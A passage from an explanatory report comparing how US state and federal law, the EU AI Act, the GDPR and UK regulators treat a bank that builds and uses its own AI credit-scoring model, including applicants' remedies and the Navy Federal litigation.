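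Colorado requires a "developer", meaning a company that makes automated technology available to others, to document that technology. A lender that builds a model only for its own use is not a developer. Alibaba probably isn't one either, because it did not market Qwen for credit decisions and the bank changed the model's purpose. The bank is therefore responsible for the model, probably without any right to documentation from Alibaba.

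Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the lender 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post.

California's privacy agency also has rules on automated decisions. They took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for important decisions such as lending have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Businesses must give notice, explain the decision on request, and generally let people opt out or appeal to a person. But the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the 1999 federal law on financial privacy, and that includes nearly everything in an application for a personal loan. The rules might still apply to a sole trader who wants a business loan, because the federal law protects only people who seek credit for personal,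 family or household use.

| State | Status in December 2026 | Main effect on a bank's own model | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | In force | Bank must justify unequal refusal rates | State officials and applicants |
| Colorado | Starts 1 January 2027 | Notice and human review after a refusal | Attorney general |
| California | In force, with some duties starting 1 January 2027 | Little, because most loan data is exempt | State officials |

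### How federal law limits the states

The bank in the example has a national charter, which gives it a defense that Earnest lacked. Under the National Bank Act, a state consumer finance law does not bind a national bank if the law prevents or significantly interferes with the bank's use of its federal powers. An OCC regulation allows national banks to make personal loans without regard to some state limits, including those on disclosures in credit documents. The bank could cite this regulation to refuse to send Colorado's notices.

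That defense may not work. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to compare each state law closely with those in its earlier cases instead of applying a simple rule. According to ABA Banking Journal, the Court has also vacated a Ninth Circuit decision on preemption, the doctrine that federal law overrides state law. Adding a sentence to a letter that a bank already has to send is a small burden, which helps Colorado's case.

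State discrimination law has stronger legal support because ECOA preserves state laws that give applicants more protection. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a state attorney general can sue a national bank to enforce state law, but cannot use the state's own subpoenas to inspect the bank's lending records before suing. Massachusetts learned about Earnest's internal chats and missing certifications through an investigation before any lawsuit. It would have to sue the $4 billion bank first and then ask a judge for the documents.

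The FCRA also bars states from adding requirements on the subject of its refusal notices, whether or not the lender has a national charter. A lender that used a credit report could argue that this blocks Colorado's notice.

The federal government has also acted against state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them in court, and he criticized Colorado's original act by name in the order. In his April 2025 order on disparate impact, he told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose that kind of liability, which could affect New Jersey's rules. Neither order can cancel a state law. That takes a court ruling, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation.

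### What an applicant can win

ECOA allows a refused applicant to recover her actual losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000, and her lawyer's fees. Suppose the bank's letter gave false reasons and left out her time in the job. If the mistake had been corrected, the model would have put her risk at about 14%, low enough for the bank's more expensive loan. If that loan charged 18% a year and she borrowed $12,000 elsewhere at 24%, she would pay about $1,330 more over three years. Few lawyers would take a case for that amount alone, so the punitive damages and fees make it easier for her to find one.

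In a class action, ECOA caps punitive damages at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is lower. The bank has $400 million in capital, so its cap would be $500,000. If it had sent false reasons to 10,000 people, each could receive at most $50 in punitive damages, on top of any actual losses they could prove.

The FCRA sets damages of $100 to $1,000 for a willful violation, even without proof of a loss, and has no cap for class actions. Reckless violations count as willful. For a negligent violation, the consumer can recover only actual losses and fees.

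But an applicant usually cannot sue over a missing FCRA notice. In 2003 Congress barred private suits for violating "this section", and most courts read those words as covering all of the Act's rules on refusal notices. If the bank never told her which credit bureau it had used, she would have to rely on a regulator or state official to act.

A refused applicant can still sue a lender that obtains her report without a permissible purpose, though courts interpret those purposes broadly. According to ABA Banking Journal, the Supreme Court declined to review a Third Circuit ruling that a lender may obtain a report for a credit transaction that the consumer neither started nor authorized. That ruling does not settle whether a lender may train a model on old reports, because training is not a transaction with the people the reports describe.

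| What went wrong | Can she sue? | Possible award |
|---|---|---|
| False or vague reasons | Yes, under ECOA | Losses, up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and fees |
| No FCRA notice | Usually not | None |
| Report obtained without a permissible purpose | Yes, under the FCRA | $100 to $1,000 or losses if willful, possible punitive damages, and fees |
| Unjustified racial gap in home loans | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act | Losses, punitive damages without a cap, and fees |
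| Unjustified racial gap in car loans | Under some state laws, or under ECOA if a court rejects the CFPB's reading | Depends on the law |

In federal court she must also show that the violation harmed her. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that 6,332 people whose credit files wrongly linked them to a government watch list could not sue over those alerts, because TransUnion had not sent the files to anyone. An applicant who received vague reasons but would have been refused anyway might face the same objection. Our applicant could answer that accurate reasons would have led her to the mistake about her job.

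Arbitration clauses are often a bigger obstacle. They send disputes to a private arbitrator and bar class actions, and many banks put them in account agreements or online application terms. The Supreme Court has generally enforced them. If our applicant already had a checking account at the bank, the account agreement might cover her complaint about the loan. She would then have to bring a claim worth about $1,330 on her own. Federal law prohibits mandatory arbitration in home loans, and a clause she accepted does not bind a state attorney general.

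### The case against Navy Federal

The largest recent suit over a lender's unseen decision process is the class action against Navy Federal Credit Union, which has $197 billion in assets. In December 2023 CNN reported, using the government's public mortgage data, that Navy Federal had approved more than 75% of white applicants for conventional home-purchase mortgages in 2022 but less than half of Black applicants. Applicants sued within days, and nine of them later filed a combined complaint under the Fair Housing Act, ECOA and other laws.

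In May 2024 Judge Leonie Brinkema dismissed their claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims under the two federal statutes continue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. Navy Federal Credit Union*. She found that approval statistics alone did not show intent, because the applicants had not given specific facts showing that they qualified for the loans, according to Duane Morris' *Virginia Federal Court Rejects Class Claims In Navy Discrimination Suit*. She also struck the class claims before the applicants could see any of Navy Federal's records, because she considered the applications too individual to handle as a class.

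On 9 February 2026 the federal appeals court in Richmond partly reversed the trial judge by two votes to one. ABA Banking Journal's *Fourth Circuit revives class action challenging Navy Federal’s mortgage lending practices* (2026) summarizes the question as whether she had been right to reject two classes so early. The court upheld her rejection of the class seeking damages. But it held that she had acted too soon on the class seeking a court order to change Navy Federal's practices, and it sent the case back so that the two sides could exchange evidence, as CU Times' *Virginia's Fourth Circuit Judges Split Ruling in Navy Federal's Discrimination Case* (2026) reported.

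This split between court orders and damages suits a case about a model. If the same software scores everyone, one order could change it for all of them, but to get damages each applicant would have to show that a fairer process would have approved her. Suppose Navy Federal had used our bank's model, and a fairer version would have refused 380 of 1,000 Black applicants instead of 450. The group would have received 70 more loans, but each of the 450 would need evidence from her own file to show that she was one of the 70.

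Before the ruling, four outside groups filed briefs supporting Navy Federal (Maatman, Bjork and Sheridan, 2026, *Fourth Circuit Splits The Baby In Deciding That Virginia District Court Erred*). The Chief Justice gave the credit union until 9 June to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026, *Navy Federal Credit Union v. Laquita Oliver*). The 2026 version of Regulation B weakens the remaining ECOA claims but not the Fair Housing Act claims.

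The applicants needed more than two years to win the chance to see how Navy Federal decides, even though they had public data and a favorable statute. A written rule is easier to challenge because applicants do not have to work out what a model has learned. In September 2026, a federal judge gave preliminary approval to a class settlement between OneAZ Credit Union and immigrants who said it had refused them because of their immigration status, not their ability to repay (MALDEF, *Judge Grants Preliminary Approval of Class-Action Settlement in Discriminatory-Lending Lawsuit*, 2026).

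If our applicant sued the $4 billion bank, she would start with less evidence than the Navy Federal applicants had, because there is no public data on the bank's personal loans. Her best evidence would probably be a reason in her refusal letter that she could disprove with her own papers, such as an employment record showing five years in the job. That would support a claim over the false reason or the misread form, but she would need the bank's records to show whether the model treats Black applicants worse.

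## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom treat a lender that builds its own model?

The $4 billion bank has duties to its US applicants because it lends money. If it were in Lyon, it would also have duties because it built the model, though most of these start only on 2 December 2027. They come from the AI Act, a 2024 European Union law that classes AI systems used to assess people's creditworthiness as "high-risk". Such systems are legal, but the firm responsible for one must test, document and register it. If the bank were in Leeds, no such law would apply, and UK regulators would judge the model under their rules for lenders.

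### When a lender becomes a provider

The AI Act puts most duties on a system's "provider" and lighter ones on its "deployer", the firm that uses it. According to the text in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a provider is a firm that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, including "for own use". A bank that builds and uses its own model is therefore both provider and deployer, even if nobody else uses the model.

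A lender that buys a finished scoring system is normally only a deployer. It becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that did not have one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that builds a recruiting tool by sending CVs and a prompt to a rented language model. The company trains nothing, but it becomes a provider because it has changed the model's purpose. By the same reasoning, a bank that only prompts Claude to judge loan applications has the same duties as one that fine-tunes Qwen.

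Fine-tuning could also make the bank responsible for its version of Qwen as a general-purpose model, which would bring separate duties. In 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, suggested that this happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If each of the 60,000 loan files has 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the software goes through them three times, it processes 36 million tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. Computing rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so the bank would use about a millionth of the computing that went into the original.

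Alibaba has no obligation to help a US bank that uses its Qwen model, but it may have to help an EU bank. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical help it will give. Free, open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, so the duty appears to cover Alibaba. In practice, a bank that downloaded Qwen under an Apache licence has no such agreement and little leverage to get one.

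### Which credit models are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, would give lenders few ways to avoid the high-risk classification. Having a loan officer review the model's output does not change the classification, because it does not change the system's purpose. Some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, but systems that profile people never are, and a model that predicts default from someone's finances is profiling that person.

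The draft does leave some lending systems out:

- those that only set prices, even if they use a credit score from another system
- those used solely for loans that the Commission considers non-essential, such as travel loans
- those that assess only companies
- those that only value collateral, such as a home

The bank's model covers all personal loans up to $12,000, so it would be high-risk. If the bank trained a separate copy only for travel loans, that copy would not be subject to the duties, even if it made the same mistakes. Excluding valuation tools is the opposite of the US approach, under which a nonbank mortgage lender's valuation software faces stricter federal rules than its credit model.

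The Commission would assess linked components together. If a language model reads payslips and a scorecard makes the decision, the combination would probably be high-risk, because the facts the language model extracts affect the score. A scorecard on its own may fall outside the Act, which covers only systems that infer how to produce their output. Lawyers disagree about whether a simple statistical formula does that.

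### What the bank would have to do

| Duty as provider | What it would mean for the bank |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Work out how the model could harm applicants, for example by misreading a form, and reduce the risk |
| Data | Check that the 60,000 loans are suitable for the purpose, and look for bias |
| Accuracy | Reach an "appropriate" level, for which the Act gives no figure |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that staff can understand, override and stop it |
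| Records | Keep technical documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months |
| Conformity | Assess the system against the requirements, sign a declaration and register the system in an EU database |
| After launch | Monitor the model, fix faults and report serious incidents |

The bank would carry out the conformity assessment itself, since the Act does not require an outside body to check credit models. Banks that follow their existing rules on internal governance also meet much of the duty to have a quality management system. The records would still go well beyond what Regulation B requires.

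As deployer, the bank would have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system and, before first using it, assess its effect on their fundamental rights. The Commission's published method for such assessments, which is aimed at EU-funded researchers, rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). The method does not average ratings across rights, so a bank that followed it could not offset a serious risk of discrimination with a low risk to privacy.

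### Retraining, and models launched before the deadline

The bank retrains its model every three months. A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Schnurr finds it unclear whether routine retraining on fresh data counts if it slightly shifts results between groups. It is also unclear whether changing a cut-off counts when the model stays the same. The bank can avoid much of the problem by describing its planned retraining in the first assessment, which gives it a reason to describe future changes broadly.

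A model already in use on 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. A bank that launches its model in November 2027 would therefore avoid duties that a bank launching one a month later must meet. Replacing Qwen with a newer model would probably end the exemption, but it is less clear whether ordinary retraining would. For banks whose scoring models also calculate their capital requirements, the Commission suggests referring to the existing definition of a material change in those models.

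The duties were originally due in August 2026. The EU delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the official amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026). EU banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*), but from August they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot.

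The amendment also lets lenders use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias if they could not do so with other data. The lender must protect the data, not pass it to anyone else, and delete it afterward. A lender that held ethnicity data could therefore test its model for bias without estimating ethnicity from names and addresses.

### Data protection law already limits automated refusals

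The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a firm makes solely by automated means and that significantly affect someone. A lender may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the lender relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

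The bank's software refuses people without any review, so the restriction clearly applies. The Court of Justice of the European Union has made it harder for lenders to avoid the restriction by adding a loan officer. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which concerned a German credit agency that supplied scores to banks, the Court held that producing a score is an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Openlayer, a software vendor, describes the test as whether the score has "a determining influence" on the outcome.

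SCHUFA concerned a score that a bank obtained from a credit agency. The Court reasoned partly that applicants would otherwise have a gap in their legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have to. A bank that scores its own applicants creates no such gap, so it could argue that the judgment does not apply. That argument seems weak if its officers approve almost every refusal the model recommends.

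The Court's second judgment, in February 2025, concerned what a firm must tell a person about an automated credit decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The explanation must let her understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied but need not hand over the algorithm, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. If a firm claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides what the person may see, as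 Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains.

The Court suggested that a firm might satisfy the duty by explaining how different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the bank could tell our applicant that lower card balances alone would have been enough for approval. In the US, that would be an incomplete list of reasons.

Unlike the FCRA, the GDPR also lets her ask for a copy of the short text that the bank's software wrote about her and have the mistake about her job corrected, because the text is personal data.

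### The new Consumer Credit Directive

Since 20 November 2026, EU countries have had to apply a revised Consumer Credit Directive, which covers most personal loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Applicants can ask for human intervention when a lender's assessment involves automated processing, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. They can give their own view, ask the lender to review its decision, and get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the automated part. The lender must also document its assessment procedures and the financial information it used, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

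A review could catch the mistake about her job, but only if she requests one and the reviewer checks her form instead of rerunning the model. The directive does not give her a right to the loan.

Countries had until 20 November 2025 to pass the necessary laws, and many were slow:

- France and Slovakia appear as fully compliant in Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation*.
- Germany was the only other early mover that Vixio's *EU's Consumer Credit Protection in the Age of Buy Now, Pay Later* (2025) named alongside France, three weeks before the deadline.
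- Malta's regulator issued its notice on the day of the deadline, in MFSA's *Circular in Relation to Directive (EU) 2023/2025* (2025).
- Denmark passed a law to take effect on 20 November 2026, according to Monthio's *CCD2 implementation*.
- Ireland had still not published its law in May 2026, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody.

These reports all predate the start date, so it is unclear how many countries were ready for it. A directive binds governments, not private firms, so in a country without an implementing law, an applicant could not enforce the new rights directly against a private bank. She would have to argue that existing national law already gives her something similar, or sue the state. The GDPR, by contrast, applies directly in every member country.

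### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, although a London lender that scores people in Dublin may have to comply with the EU's. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations for models in a supervisory statement called SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It has five principles, which ask banks to:

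1. identify their models and rank them by risk
2. put senior people in charge
3. develop and use models carefully
4. have independent staff validate them
5. limit the damage when a model performs badly

SS1/23 resembles the US agencies' guidance and also lacks the force of law, but it does not exclude generative AI. Its definition of a model includes the bank's fine-tuned copy of Qwen. It also expects a bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk, which gives the regulator an individual to question. However, it applies only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. A bank with $4 billion in assets would probably not have that permission.

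The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, covers nonbank lenders as well as banks. In 2025 it said it did not plan new rules for AI because its existing ones were enough. The most important is the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid foreseeable harm and monitor whether some groups do worse than others. The FCA also started a service in which firms can test AI on real customers with its support.

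In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized the regulators' "wait and see" approach and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year on how its consumer rules apply to AI. The FCA argues for general principles because detailed rules would soon be out of date. The committee's concern is reasonable for credit models, because the Consumer Duty does not specify how a lender should check an attribution method or how large a gap in refusal rates is too large. Also in January, the FCA began a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI may change retail financial services.

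UK lenders, unlike American ones, have no general duty to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it. Data protection law imposes further duties if no human meaningfully reviewed the decision. Since February 2026, a new data law has given firms more freedom to make most such decisions, but they must still tell the person, let her respond, and offer human intervention. The EU Court's two judgments do not bind UK courts.

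### Duties on building and duties on lending

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of a refusal | Specific reasons, sometimes only on request | On request, if the lender used automated processing | No general duty to give reasons |
| Human review | No federal right | On request | On request, if no person was meaningfully involved |
| Correcting the lender's own record | No right under the FCRA | Yes | Yes |
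| Unintended racial gap in refusals | Unlawful for home loans if unjustified, disputed for others | Unlawful if unjustified | Unlawful if unjustified |
| Duties for building a credit model | Guidance, mainly for large banks | Law from December 2027, plus guidance | Guidance for some banks |

Most rows in the table concern duties that come with lending and apply whether the lender uses a scorecard or Qwen, so regulators don't have to decide what counts as AI. But these duties often depend on a refused applicant asking questions, and people whose forms the bank's software misread would rarely know to ask.

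To meet the AI Act's requirements on data and accuracy, the bank, as the model's builder, would have to test its software before using it to refuse anyone. Those tests should find the misread forms. If the bank shared its fine-tuned model with another lender, it would also have to explain the model's limits to that lender, which US lending law does not require.

The disadvantage is that the builder's duties depend on classifications that a lender can dispute or plan around, such as whether a loan is for travel, whether retraining is a significant change, or whether a model launched in November or December 2027. The bank also judges its own compliance, against requirements that set no maximum error rate. A careful bank would learn a great deal from this assessment, but a careless one could sign the declaration without finding the misread forms. An applicant in Lyon would then have to rely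 on the rights to an explanation and a correction that she already has.
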